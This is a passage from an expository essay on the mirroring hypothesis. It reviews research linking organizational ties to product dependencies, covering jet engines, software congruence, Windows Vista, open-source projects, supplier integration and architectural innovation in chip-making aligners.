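One of the most detailed comparisons of this kind comes from hardware. In *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004) studied a large Pratt & Whitney aircraft engine with 54 components, each with its own design team. Experts on the engine identified which components depended on which, and team members reported which other teams they had asked for technical information.

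| | Teams communicated | Teams did not communicate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components had a known dependency | 349 | 220 | 569 |
| Components had no known dependency | 74 | 2,219 | 2,293 |

Dependencies and communication agreed in 90% of the cells, but that figure overstates how closely they matched. Most pairs of components had no dependency, so the two would have agreed in 80% of the cells even if the teams had never communicated. The 349 cells with both a dependency and communication are better evidence, since about 84 would be expected if the same amount of communication had been spread at random. Communication followed the dependencies closely, but 39% of the known dependencies had no direct communication between the teams.

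The gaps were more common at the boundaries between the engine's systems. The firm had grouped its teams to match the eight systems, which included the fan and the combustion chamber. Of the dependencies between components in different systems, 52% had no matching communication. Overall, teams missed 28% of strong dependencies and 47% of weak ones, but Sosa and colleagues found no evidence that a dependency's strength helped teams overcome a boundary. Engineers later said they had mistaken many strong dependencies on other systems for weak ones.

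Some mismatches did no harm. Two teams in the same group could often get what they needed through a third team. Many of the 74 unexpected exchanges were useful, because teams had come across hidden dependencies. A turbine team, for instance, realized it had to talk to a fan team about a test that would send high loads through the whole engine.

Other mismatches were expensive. Teams did not communicate directly about seventy strong dependencies, and Sosa and colleagues trace two major setbacks to missed dependencies of this kind. One overloaded parts in early tests, so the firm had to redesign them and rebuild the test engines. The other shortened the life of a critical component, and was much costlier to fix because nobody noticed it until the first engines were in service. These cases are better evidence of cause than the counts are, because engineers could trace the damage to a particular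 dependency that two teams had not discussed. However, they do not show how often a missed dependency leads to damage.

### Socio-technical congruence

The jet-engine study counts mismatches but does not relate their number to each component's quality. *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality* examines that relationship at a large car maker, measuring quality by warranty repairs. According to MacCormack and colleagues, an earlier version of this research found higher quality in subsystems whose teams matched their communication to the technical interfaces.

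Software researchers call such a match socio-technical congruence. Cataldo and Herbsleb (2013), in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, begin by working out who needs to coordinate with whom. Let A be a table of developers and files with a 1 wherever a developer has changed a file, and let D be a table of how often each pair of files has changed together in the past. Then

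R = A × D × Aᵀ

is a table of developers by developers, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. Two developers need to coordinate if their entry in R is not zero. Congruence compares these needs with the ties that exist:

congruence = (pairs who need to coordinate and have a tie) / (pairs who need to coordinate)

Suppose developers have often changed Invoice and Prices together. Ana is now working on Invoice, while Ben and Carla are working on Prices, so all three pairs of people need to coordinate. If only Ana and Ben talk, congruence is 1/3.

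Mirroring concerns both missing and unnecessary ties, but only missing ties lower the congruence score. A firm that put all its developers in one team would have perfect congruence by team membership, however much time they wasted in meetings.

Cataldo and Herbsleb applied it to two companies. One had 114 developers in eight teams working on a data-storage product, and the other had 380 developers in 37 teams working on software for cars. For both, they counted being on the same team and working at the same location as ties. For the storage company, they also counted online chats and comments on the same change request, which is a record of a defect to fix or a feature to add.

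Files whose changes had higher congruence by team membership were less likely to need repair for a defect. The estimated probability fell by 18.6% at the storage company and 7.6% at the car-software company from the lowest to the highest congruence observed. The arrangement of dependencies mattered much more. A file is more clustered when more of the files that change with it also change with one another. The most clustered files were 71.6% less likely to have a defect than the least clustered at the storage company, and 90.4% less likely at the car-software company.

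Both companies also completed change requests faster when congruence was higher. Cataldo, Wagstrom and Herbsleb had reported in 2006 that congruence shortened development time. In the later study, Cataldo and Herbsleb describe the effect of each kind of congruence as "relatively small". Taken together, the kinds ranked second among the factors that shortened completion at the storage company and third at the car-software company, behind experience at both.

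These are correlations, and other differences between changes could produce them. Cataldo and Herbsleb adjusted their estimates of completion time for the size of each change, the developers' experience, the teams' workload and whether the work spanned several sites, but a change that fits within one team may still be easier in ways these adjustments miss. Developers' ability could also matter. At the storage company, 18 developers made half of all the changes, and over time they became good at reaching the right people through chat and comments. Such developers might both finish sooner and know whom to ask, even if asking did little to speed up the work.

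Developers' coordination needs kept changing. In an average month, a developer at the storage company needed to coordinate with 27.2 others, 2.9 of whom were new since the month before. At the car-software company, 5.3 of 25.8 were new. Congruence by team membership declined over time in both projects, so teams that matched the work at the start matched it less well later, and a growing share of the dependencies ran between teams. *Development Bursts, Socio-Technical Congruence, and Delivery* criticizes most research on congruence for treating it as a property of a whole project that changes only slowly.

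### Predicting failures in Windows Vista

Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, asked whether they could predict a piece of code's failures from the organization that developed it. They studied 3,404 binaries (compiled program files) from Microsoft's Windows Vista, totaling more than 50 million lines of code.

They described each binary with eight organizational measures, including how many engineers had edited it, how many of those had since left the company, and how many departments had made more than a tenth of the edits. Another measure was how far down the hierarchy there was a manager whose staff had made at least three quarters of the edits. They fitted a statistical model to two thirds of the binaries and used it to predict which of the rest would be prone to failure in the six months after release. They repeated this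 with 50 random splits, and also built models from more traditional measures.

| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of code changes | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code that tests had run | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

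The organizational model did best on both measures. Of the binaries it flagged, 86.2% were failure-prone, and it flagged 84% of all failure-prone binaries. Part of its lead may come from counting how many times engineers had edited each binary, which is hardly organizational information and was also used by the model based on code changes.

This study did not test mirroring, although researchers sometimes cite it in support of Conway. Its eight measures cover how widely the work on each binary was spread across people and departments, and none compares ties between engineers with dependencies in the code. A binary that many departments had edited would therefore look risky even if everyone who needed to coordinate had done so.

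The results could help Microsoft decide which binaries to test most thoroughly, whatever caused the failures. They are weaker grounds for reorganizing, because a difficult or faulty binary may need help from many engineers before its release, so the problems could have led to the larger number of engineers. Nagappan and colleagues could not rule this out by predicting later failures, because a binary that had problems during development may well keep having them after release.

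### No effect in 25 open-source projects

A much broader test found no benefit from congruence. Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence*, examined 25 open-source projects with between 25 and about 1,350 developers each. For each three-month period of a project's history, they identified pairs of developers who had changed the same file, or two files that depended on each other, and checked whether those developers had communicated by email or in the issue tracker.

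The analysis used three definitions of dependency between files: they changed together, they were linked by function calls or similar connections in the code, or they had related comments. The researchers also shuffled the links in each network at random, keeping the number of links for each developer and file. The numbers of matched and unmatched pairs in the real networks were almost always ones that shuffling was very unlikely to produce, so the measured patterns were not just noise.

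Yet congruence had no meaningful relation to the number of bugs in a file relative to its size, or to how many of its lines developers changed. In the models, congruence rarely accounted for more than 10% of the combined weight of all the predictors, and often for less than 5%. Its effect was favourable in some periods and unfavourable in others. File length and the number of developers who worked on the file mattered far more.

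Mauerer and colleagues also compared congruence in one period with quality in the periods before and after. A lack of communication might cause bugs that appear only later, or bugs might lead people to communicate more afterwards. They found no relation in either direction.

Several differences may explain why their results conflict with those of Cataldo and Herbsleb. People who share a team or an office can talk a great deal without leaving a record, whereas Mauerer and colleagues could count only public messages. They weighted every exchange equally because they knew of no objective way to measure its importance, so two developers who argued about trivia counted the same as two who settled a serious conflict. Such measurement errors tend to hide small effects. Volunteers may also coordinate by reading one another's code, in which case a missing message does not mean anything went wrong.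 Still, an effect large enough to guide the management of an ordinary open-source project should have appeared in at least one of the 25 they studied.

The data end in 2017, when people still wrote nearly all software. Congruence measures assume that the person who submits a change knows what it depends on. If a developer submits code that an AI agent wrote, the version-control system may record only the developer's name. The agent may have worked out an interface with another agent or guessed it, and neither would appear on a mailing list. Anyone repeating these tests on such code would need the agents' logs to find out which ties existed.

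## Organizations that do well without mirroring

Mauerer and colleagues found that files in the open-source projects they studied were no buggier when the developers who shared them had no record of talking to each other. If those developers did not talk in private either, something else kept their changes compatible. The same puzzle arises with firms that buy closely connected parts from one another, and with teams in one office that design loosely connected products.

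### Firms that know more than they make

Jet engine makers buy many parts of the engine's control system, which regulates the flow of fuel and air, from specialist suppliers. In *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm* (2001), Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt argue that an engine maker needs to keep its knowledge of the work it outsources, because the technologies in an engine develop at different speeds and some dependencies between its parts are unpredictable. The principle of information hiding, by contrast, would suggest that the engine maker could stop studying this work. In *Unpacking the Black Box of Modularity* (2001), Brusoni and Prencipe use the term "systems integrator" for a firm that keeps such knowledge and uses it to coordinate its suppliers.

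Colfer and Baldwin call this arrangement partial mirroring. The work is divided by module, with each supplier responsible for its own part, but the integrator also knows about tasks it doesn't perform.

Prencipe (2004), in *Change, Coordination, and Capabilities*, studied the three largest makers of aircraft engines, anonymized as Companies A, B and C. Company C bought its control hardware from independent suppliers. When digital electronics replaced hydromechanical controls in the 1980s, it was slower than its rivals to follow the new technology and had trouble fitting it into its engines. It then built its own expertise, partly through long-term partnerships with universities, and caught up. Its suppliers made the hardware to its specifications. Company C wrote the core software that governs the engine, but only set requirements for the software that checks signals and detects faults.

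Engine makers gave up such knowledge of the external gearbox, which relied on mature technology and had a well-understood interface with the engine. Specialist suppliers designed and built it. In the 1990s, engine makers developed much more powerful engines for the Boeing 777, and the old interface began to cause problems. In 1997, bearings in one gearbox seized for lack of lubrication, and Cathay Pacific and Dragonair had to ground their Airbus A330s. Debris from the bearings of another gearbox led an airline to suspend some transatlantic flights.

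The failures affected Companies A and C. Company C had bought its gearbox under an ordinary contract, but Company A had a long-standing partner that shared the project's risks, and its development team worked in the same place as the partner's. Company A therefore had the ties required under the mirroring hypothesis. According to Prencipe, both companies had cut back their own work on gearboxes so far that they could no longer fit one into a new kind of engine. Company C's technical director said, "We kept outsourcing gearboxes, and we have lost the ability to integrate them!"

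Company B's gearbox came from a supplier in its own industrial group, and its engine performed well. The comparison is hard to interpret because Company B differed from the others in ownership as well as knowledge. Prencipe also compared patents and found that Company B had become more specialized in gearboxes while Company C had become less so. But each engine maker's patent count includes the patents of any supplier in its group, so it cannot show what Company B's own engineers knew.

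### When the extra knowledge is worth its cost

Brusoni and Prencipe's *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* (2001) illustrates uneven development with the laptop, whose processor has improved much faster than its battery. A laptop maker that buys both has to decide with each new processor how much processing power the battery can support, because neither supplier can decide this alone. The paper's example of unpredictable dependencies is noise and vibration in a car, which depend on the body, chassis, engine and drive-train together in ways that engineers do not fully understand. The car may therefore rattle at high speed even if every supplier meets its specification.

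Brusoni and Prencipe combine the two conditions to predict how firms will organize:

| | Predictable dependencies | Unpredictable dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies change slowly | Buying on the market (personal computers) | A systems integrator and its suppliers (cars) |
| Technologies change fast | A systems integrator and its suppliers (drug research) | One firm, or exclusive long-term suppliers (mobile phone systems) |

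An integrator has to pay for engineers whose work brings in no revenue of its own. In 2008, Rolls-Royce planned a joint venture with Goodrich, which supplied most of its engine controls. The OFT, Britain's competition authority at the time, reported in its decision *Anticipated joint venture between Goodrich Corporation and Rolls-Royce plc* (2009) that Rolls-Royce's contribution was mainly engineers, and that the firms could not attribute any particular revenue to their work. Prencipe found that engine makers limit this cost by varying their involvement. A firm may set only the requirements for one engine's controls, then do most of the development for the next to keep the skill.

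The OFT decision also suggests that knowledge often supplements ties instead of replacing them. Pratt & Whitney and its controls supplier Hamilton Sundstrand belonged to the same group, as did the French engine maker Snecma and its supplier Hispano-Suiza. Rolls-Royce was moving closer to its own main supplier through its joint venture.

Mukai (2014), in *Technological Change from Analog to Digital Aircraft Engine Control System*, disputes the explanation based on uneven rates of change. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt had linked looser relations between engine makers and suppliers to the arrival of digital controls in the early 1980s. Mukai points out that electronics had entered engine controls gradually before then, and that engines improved greatly in the 1960s and 1970s, controls in the 1980s, and engines again in the 1990s. If engines and controls always developed unevenly, unevenness alone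 cannot explain why relations changed when they did.

More recent data support the claim that integrators know a lot, but not the reason given for it. Turkina, Van Assche and Mudambi (2025), in *Cross-Border Innovation for Global Value Chain Orchestration*, compared five leading engine makers with their suppliers, customers and partners from 2002 to 2014. The engine makers' patents covered a wider range of technologies, even after adjusting for firm size and research spending. Turkina and colleagues conclude that this lead grew as engines became more complex, but the equation they describe has no term for how the lead changed over time. Some engine makers may also patent widely because they have other businesses, such as Rolls-Royce's marine and nuclear businesses.

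### Coordinating through the work itself

Colfer and Baldwin's review includes 18 descriptive studies of open collaborative projects, ten of which (56%) found no mirroring. In five of the ten, people briefly formed groups to work on closely connected problems. In four others, core developers contributed to many modules. Colfer and Baldwin label the tenth study flawed, and excluding it lowers the share to nine of 17 (53%).

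They explain these results by the nature of digital work, which everyone can inspect, change and test. Suppose the booking site were an open-source project and a volunteer wanted to change how Messages writes dates. The volunteer could read the code for Calendar and Form, make the change, run the site and check whether the free dates still appeared. If they did not, the volunteer could correct or undo the change without contacting the person who wrote Calendar. Researchers call this kind of coordination stigmergy, a term they also use for how social insects coordinate through the traces they leave in their surroundings.

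Software contests are a notable example because the participants are rivals. In the contests that Gulley described in 2004, competitors could see and copy one another's code. They made rapid, small changes to it, and the winning program was the "tangled effort of dozens of people". Because everyone had the same goal, competitors had reason to judge a change by its effect on the whole program, whereas the units in Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulations considered only their own part and kept undoing one another's work.

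In other projects, contributors did talk to each other. Elliott and Scacchi found in 2003 that contributors to GNU, a large free-software project, worked together through mailing lists and instant messages, often in real time. Colfer and Baldwin therefore do not regard temporary groups as strong evidence against mirroring. Members have close ties while they work together, and digital tools make such ties quick and easy to form.

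Open projects may also need few ties because their parts have few dependencies. Four studies in the review found that open-source programs were simpler and more modular than proprietary ones, while three others found no strict division into modules and no match between modules and groups of developers. In 2014, Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak offered a way to reconcile these findings. They found that most programs have one core of interdependent files surrounded by loosely connected ones, and that the core is consistently smaller in open-source programs. A change outside the core seldom affects many other files, so the developer who makes it has little to discuss with others, even if nobody has assigned the modules to separate groups.

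The core is the best place to compare the two explanations. If visible code can replace conversation, developers should need little conversation even there. The most active contributors to open projects communicate with one another often, which favours the explanation based on modularity. However, Colfer and Baldwin found no study that had checked whether these contributors worked on the technical core. They also accept that stigmergy works only when people can choose well without predicting what others will do. If so, visible code replaces conversation mainly where the dependencies already required little of it.

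### Departing from mirroring on purpose

Conway's argument implies that people who talk all day will design closely connected parts. Colfer and Baldwin agree that this usually happens, because colleagues can easily settle a problem between two modules by talking, and the modules gradually merge. But they found four cases in which close-knit teams within a firm deliberately created modular designs. For example, a Netscape team redesigned the Mozilla web browser after open-source developers rejected its code as too complex, and the new version did the same things with a more modular structure. At Black & Decker, several departments together created a set of standard components for a wide range of power tools.

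Managers and engineers in these firms made modularity a priority, and fixed rules replaced much of the conversation they would otherwise have needed to coordinate. All four cases were successes, but the review also includes ten organizations that modularized too early and did badly, so the four cases don't show how likely a firm that imitates Netscape is to succeed. The mismatch was also mild, since the teams had more ties than their modular designs required. Cataldo and Herbsleb's measure of congruence counts only missing ties, so the teams would not have lost any points on it.

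Firms that share closely connected work with other firms can talk to each other, but they have no common boss to settle disputes, and each might exploit what it learns. Some rely on a relational contract, an agreement that holds because both sides value the continuing relationship, even if no court could enforce it.

Suppose a supplier could make a one-time gain of $5 million by passing a customer's design to a rival. The relationship is worth $2 million a year to the supplier, and each year there is a probability q that it will continue for another year. Leaving aside interest, the expected value of the future relationship is

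2 × (q + q² + q³ + …) = 2q/(1 − q) million dollars

If q is 0.8, the future relationship is worth $8 million to the supplier, which does better by keeping the design secret. If q is 0.6, the relationship is worth only $3 million, and the supplier does better by betraying the customer. Customers can therefore make cooperation safer by giving suppliers reasons to expect a long relationship.

Toyota, Honda and Nissan did this by setting up teaching programmes at their suppliers' plants and agreeing on clear rules for sharing the financial gains. The suppliers shared their knowledge in return. Apple and the manufacturer SCI combined both kinds of contract. Apple made an enforceable promise to buy parts for three years, and in other sections, which no court could enforce, the two firms agreed to assess together whether each other's innovations were feasible.

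Such cooperation needs a willing partner. When Polaroid was developing its SX-70 camera, it tried to work with outside suppliers on the film and batteries, but they were unresponsive, and Polaroid eventually designed and made both itself. Colfer and Baldwin note that in the successful cases, bringing all the necessary knowledge into one firm would have been slow and expensive.

### Air conditioners and demanding customers

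Cabigiosu and Camuffo's air-conditioning study tested whether communication is useful where the hypothesis predicts, which case studies of whole firms cannot show. Buyers and suppliers shared less information about loosely coupled components with a stable architecture. The study also measured how well each supply relationship performed. Relationships with more information sharing did better, but the benefit was smaller when the component was more modular. Modularity by itself made no difference to performance. These results support the idea behind mirroring, that a good interface can substitute for conversation and that conversation is most valuable where parts are closely connected. However, the evidence comes from only three firms in one industry, and buyers may share more with suppliers who already perform well.

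Customers can also affect how much integration a product needs. Leo (2022), in *Breaking Mirror for the Customers*, studied 173 firms that build computer systems on Intel's x86 standard. The firms all used the same architecture, so it could not explain differences between them. They could buy nearly all the components ready-made, so Leo counted a decision not to use these as a departure from mirroring. Firms were more likely to depart from mirroring when their customers demanded high performance or would lose a lot of money if the system failed.

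Leo's explanation is that these firms fine-tune the whole system. For example, engineers at a busy website may adjust the network and database settings together to get more data through. They don't change the standard interfaces, but they need to know how the components work inside.

This is a departure from mirroring only if standard interfaces remove the dependencies between components. The best network setting may still depend on the database setting, and customers with modest demands never notice. A firm that integrates its work to tune the two together may be mirroring the real dependencies more closely than its competitors do. The data also cover only a single point in time, so they cannot rule out that integrated firms attract demanding customers.

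### Can the hypothesis still be refuted?

With all these exceptions, the mirroring hypothesis can accommodate almost any result, so it rules out very little as a claim about organizations in general. If a mirrored firm fails, it may have missed a new architecture. If an unmirrored firm succeeds, it may have had a relational contract or broken the mirror on purpose. If an unmirrored firm fails, it may have modularized too early.

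The number of organizations that do well without mirroring depends on which ties researchers count. Of the 13 unmirrored organizations that performed well in Colfer and Baldwin's review, nine relied on relational contracts. Colfer and Baldwin classed them as unmirrored because the dependencies crossed firm boundaries. But many of these partners talked constantly, like the Chrysler and supplier engineers who redesigned the Jeep's wipers. The table shows the results if all nine count as mirrored because of their communication.

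| | Performed well | Performed poorly | Share that performed well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored, original count | 21 | 6 | 78% |
| Unmirrored, original count | 13 | 10 | 57% |
| Mirrored, after moving the nine | 30 | 6 | 83% |
| Unmirrored, after moving the nine | 4 | 10 | 29% |

The gap grows from 21 percentage points to 55, even though the organizations and their results haven't changed. Moving all nine is probably too generous, since some partners coordinated through shared design tools and had few direct ties. Still, a researcher who chose which kind of tie to count after seeing the results could make the evidence look weak or strong.

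The conditions for an exception can be just as hard to identify in advance. Before the Boeing 777, the engine gearbox seemed to have slow-changing technology and predictable dependencies, so by Brusoni and Prencipe's table, a firm should have bought it on the market. They also list the personal computer among products with stable technology, even though the laptop is their example of uneven change. Firms with similar products can also choose differently. According to *Outsourcing of strategic resources and capabilities*, Airbus went back to developing and producing flight controls in-house while Boeing outsourced them, partly because their financial strategies differed.

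A narrower hypothesis can still be proven wrong, provided researchers decide in advance which dependencies matter, which ties count and what makes an architecture stable. For example, the air-conditioning firms would have contradicted it if they had shared as much information about loosely coupled components as about closely coupled ones. For whole firms, however, Cabigiosu and Camuffo argue that greater modularity may go with either less or more information sharing, depending on strategy and capabilities, so neither result would contradict their argument.

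The claim about performance needs a different test. Researchers could list a stable product's known dependencies and compare how often problems arise at those with and without a matching organizational tie. If problems were equally common in both groups, after allowing for how difficult each dependency is to manage, the hypothesis would be wrong about that product.

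## When a product's dependencies change and established firms fail

A firm whose teams match its product's dependencies benefits from the match only while those dependencies last. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, tried to explain why established firms sometimes lose their markets to products that contain almost nothing new. Xerox had invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier. When rivals brought out smaller and more reliable copiers in the mid-1970s, Xerox took almost eight years to introduce a competitive one and lost half its market share. Engineers at RCA built a prototype of a portable transistor radio in the mid-1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony entered the American market with such radios, which it made for many years with technology licensed from RCA.

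### Four kinds of innovation

Henderson and Clark separate knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of its architecture, the way the components work together. Each component embodies a core idea, such as using an electric motor to turn a fan. An architectural innovation changes how the components interact but keeps their core ideas. Most of the examples in the table are from the point of view of a firm that makes large ceiling fans.

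| | Core ideas stay the same | Core ideas change |
|---|---|---|
| **Interactions stay the same** | Incremental innovation: a better blade or a stronger motor | Modular innovation: a digital telephone dial in place of an analogue one |
| **Interactions change** | Architectural innovation: a portable fan | Radical innovation: central air conditioning |

An architectural innovation changes the marks in a dependency matrix but hardly changes the list of items. The four types of innovation differ by degree. An architectural innovation often starts with a change to one component. Making a fan smaller, for example, creates new interactions between motor size, blade dimensions and the amount of air the fan can move.

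### How a good fit becomes a handicap

Young industries try many architectures. Early cars had petrol, electric or steam engines, and some had tillers instead of steering wheels. Once an industry settles on one architecture, firms stop studying the alternatives and compete by improving components. Henderson and Clark argue that what a firm knows about the architecture then turns into habits of three kinds:

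- Communication channels: the motor and blade designers meet every week.
- Information filters: the designers of the controls ask about the motor's torque and power but ignore what it is made of.
- Problem-solving strategies: anyone who wants a quieter fan starts with the motor and the housing.

These habits save time because nobody has to think them through again. But suppose the fan maker has one team per component, and the teams talk wherever the matrix below has an x. The firm now develops a portable fan, in which the blade's performance and the housing's weight affect each other. An N marks each new dependency.

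```
           Blade  Motor  Controls  Housing
Blade        -      x       .         N
Motor        x      -       x         x
Controls     .      x       -         .
Housing      N      x       .         -
```

The blade and housing teams have no regular contact. If the new fan shakes, the housing team may blame the motor, because the motor caused such problems in the past. By Cataldo and Herbsleb's measure, congruence falls only from 100% to 75%, since three of the four pairs of teams that need to coordinate still talk. Even 75% may overstate how well the teams coordinate because, as Henderson and Clark point out, the motor and blade designers will keep meeting but may discuss the wrong things.

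A radical innovation makes the gaps in a firm's knowledge easier to notice. A maker of ceiling fans knows that it does not understand compressors, but most of its skills still apply to a portable fan, so its engineers may think they understand the whole product. In the 1970s, one car maker's engineers used their usual methods to design a bonnet from a new kind of steel that allowed thinner, lighter panels. In tests, the bonnets shook with the engine's vibrations. The engineers then realized that their methods worked well for ordinary steel but that nobody quite knew why.

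Once an established firm recognizes the change, it must still learn the new dependencies and work out which of its old habits to drop. New firms also have to learn the dependencies, but they can organize around them from the beginning.

### Five generations of chip-making equipment

Henderson and Clark tested these ideas on photolithographic aligners, machines used to make computer chips. An aligner positions a patterned mask over a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, then shines light through the mask to transfer the pattern. The researchers collected costs and sales for every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986. They also interviewed more than 100 people and sent them the histories of the firms for correction.

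The industry went through four changes of architecture. The table shows shares of each generation's total sales up to 1986, adjusted for inflation.

| Generation | How it works | Interactions that became critical | Largest seller | An earlier leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Mask touches the wafer | – | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity aligner | Small gap between mask and wafer | Gap-setting mechanism with other components | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
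| Scanner | Scanning mirrors project the mask's image | Lens with other components | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | Lens projects the image onto one part of the wafer after another | Lens with light source; stage with alignment system | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Larger lens, with separate alignment at each site | Lens with mechanical system | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

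Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. In the previous five years, its designers had reduced the smallest pattern their machines could print from 15 microns to five. Contact between mask and wafer could damage the mask or contaminate the wafer, so in 1973 Kasper introduced the first contact aligner that could also leave a gap between them. Nearly half the aligners it sold from 1974 onward had this feature, but customers rarely used it. Kasper's sales declined, and it left the industry in 1981.

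The mask and wafer must be parallel during exposure. This is fairly easy in a contact aligner, where they press against each other. The gap-setting mechanism separates them only while the operator lines them up, so its precision hardly matters. In a proximity aligner, the same mechanism has to hold the mask at exactly the right height and angle throughout the exposure. How well it does this depends as much on how it works with the rest of the machine as on its own design. Kasper treated the proximity aligner as a modified contact aligner and changed the mechanism only slightly.

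When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper mostly blamed the customers' own errors in processing wafers, which it believed had been the main cause of trouble with contact aligners. A team at Kasper also evaluated Canon's proximity aligner by the criteria the firm used for its own machines. The redesigned gap mechanism was unimportant under those criteria, so the team overlooked it and dismissed the machine as "merely a copy".

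Later leaders made similar mistakes. Perkin-Elmer's engineers correctly forecast how individual components of scanners and steppers would improve, but missed how better lenses and better light-sensitive chemicals would together favour the stepper. GCA also called Nikon's machine a copy at first. Even after it recognized the threat, it struggled to respond because its engineers worked in departments organized by component, and few were responsible for the interactions Nikon had changed.

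The case histories are stronger evidence than the list of leaders, because they show engineers looking at the crucial information and misreading it. But leaders also lost their position when the architecture had not changed. Kulicke and Soffa introduced the first commercially successful aligner in 1965 and had almost no competition for years, yet by 1974 Cobilt and Kasper had replaced it while contact aligners were still the standard. Kasper also had trouble with high-volume manufacturing and went through several changes of top management. Henderson and Clark accept that other factors contributed in every case.

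### The modularity trap

Firms that rely on suppliers for separate modules face a version of this problem that Chesbrough and Kusunoki named the modularity trap. Ernst (2004) summarizes their research in *Limits to Modularity*. In their account, a single firm can best manage a new technology at first, because its dependencies are poorly understood. As engineers learn to define the interfaces, specialist suppliers take over the modules. When the modular design reaches its performance limits, the next technology brings back tightly linked design. Firms that have kept only the skills to work within the old interfaces then can't put the new product together.

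Their evidence comes from the heads that read and write data in hard disk drives. When thin-film heads replaced iron-oxide ones, drive makers that also made heads adopted the new type years before independent head suppliers did. Magneto-resistive heads came next. They let engineers use separate elements for writing and reading and optimize each for its purpose, as *magnetoresistive heads* explains. But the design of the head was interdependent with the disks, the arm mechanism and the signal-processing electronics. IBM, Hitachi and Fujitsu, which made their own heads, found it easier to work out these dependencies. Western Digital, Maxtor, NEC and Toshiba, which did not, fell into the trap.

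IBM, Hitachi and Fujitsu may also have had more money for research, but that explains their lead over NEC and Toshiba less convincingly, because those were large electronics companies too. The winners were established firms, even though the new heads changed both a component's core idea and how it interacted with other parts. Whether one firm controlled the parts that had become dependent on one another seems to have mattered more here than how long that firm had been in the industry.

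*The Power of Integrality* describes a similar return to tightly linked design in bicycle drive trains, where Shimano's integrated product turned a competitive industry into a near-monopoly. Chesbrough (2003) adds in *Towards a Dynamics of Modularity* that a firm's earlier choices can make the trap harder to escape.

### Was the problem ability or incentive?

Economists have a different explanation for why incumbents, the firms already in a market, lose to newcomers. They argue that incumbents spend too little on innovations that would make their own products obsolete, because they have less to gain from them. Suppose an incumbent earns $10 million a year from its current machine, and a new machine that replaces it would earn $12 million. A newcomer would gain $12 million by introducing the new machine, but the incumbent would gain only $2 million. The argument is weaker if the incumbent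 expects a newcomer to introduce the machine anyway. The incumbent would then lose its $10 million by doing nothing, so introducing the machine is worth $12 million to it as well.

Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, compared the economic and organizational explanations using data from the aligner industry. The economic explanation concerns how much firms spend on research, and the organizational one concerns how much they achieve with it. Incumbents spent more than newcomers on incremental innovation, as the economic theory predicts. But when they tried to exploit radical innovations, their research was significantly less productive than newcomers', as the organizational theory predicts.

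The two explanations can also work together. Wu, Wan and Levinthal quote Henderson's conclusion that incumbents seem to have expected their research on organizationally radical innovations to be less productive, and therefore spent no more on it than newcomers did. According to AcaWiki's *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, all the innovations in Henderson's data were incremental in the economic sense, meaning that existing machines could still compete with the new ones. The study therefore could not show how incumbents behave when an innovation threatens all their existing profits. It also used the same industry as the original cases, so it is not an independent confirmation.

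*Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992) found that newcomers to the disk drive industry had an advantage in architectural innovation but not in component innovation. This finding fits Henderson and Clark's argument, but it also fits a third explanation, that incumbents fail because they listen too closely to existing customers, who don't want the new product. That could explain why RCA passed over the transistor radio, which seemed inferior at the time. It doesn't explain Kasper's failure, because Kasper's customers were complaining about the problem that Canon solved.

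Kasper was first to offer the new feature, so a reluctance to innovate cannot explain its failure either. Chandy and Tellis, in *The Incumbent's Curse*, examine the common belief that large incumbents rarely introduce radical innovations. Kasper instead failed because it did not understand what the feature required of the rest of the machine.

### Incumbents that survived

Canon lost the lead when scanners replaced proximity aligners, but it still won 21% of scanner sales. Car makers also recovered after they followed the example of the personal computer industry and tried to hand whole modules to suppliers. According to Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae (2015), they reversed course and regained control over their suppliers as the costs and risks became clear. But the car makers had misjudged the dependencies in a car, whereas Kasper faced a real change in its product. The car makers' recovery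 shows that firms can undo a bad division of work, but it is weaker evidence that they can adapt to a new architecture.

Kaplan and Henderson observe in *Organizational Rigidity, Incentives and Technological Change* that firms are commonly advised to give the new technology to a separate unit with its own processes and often its own pay incentives. Such a unit would avoid the old channels and filters. But most of the firm's component knowledge is still useful after an architectural innovation, so a unit cut off from the rest of the firm could lose access to that knowledge, which is the incumbent's main advantage. A firm can get some protection without a separate unit by keeping knowledge of the parts its suppliers make, as the aircraft engine makers did.

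### Can firms recognize the change in time?

Predictions of technological change are often wrong, even when they rest on physics. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, describes how experts began in 1977 to forecast the end of aligners that use light. The size of the smallest detail an aligner can print is

resolution = k₁ × wavelength / NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures the size of the lens, and k₁ depends on the lens and the light-sensitive chemical. A larger lens prints finer details but reduces the depth of focus, the range of heights over which the image stays sharp:

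depth of focus = k₂ × wavelength / NA²

Chip makers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution, which limits the numerical aperture (NA) to k₂/(3k₁). At the time, k₁ was 1 and k₂ was 0.5, so the maximum NA was 0.167. The shortest wavelength that seemed practical was 0.24 microns, so the resolution limit was 0.24/0.167, or 1.44 microns.

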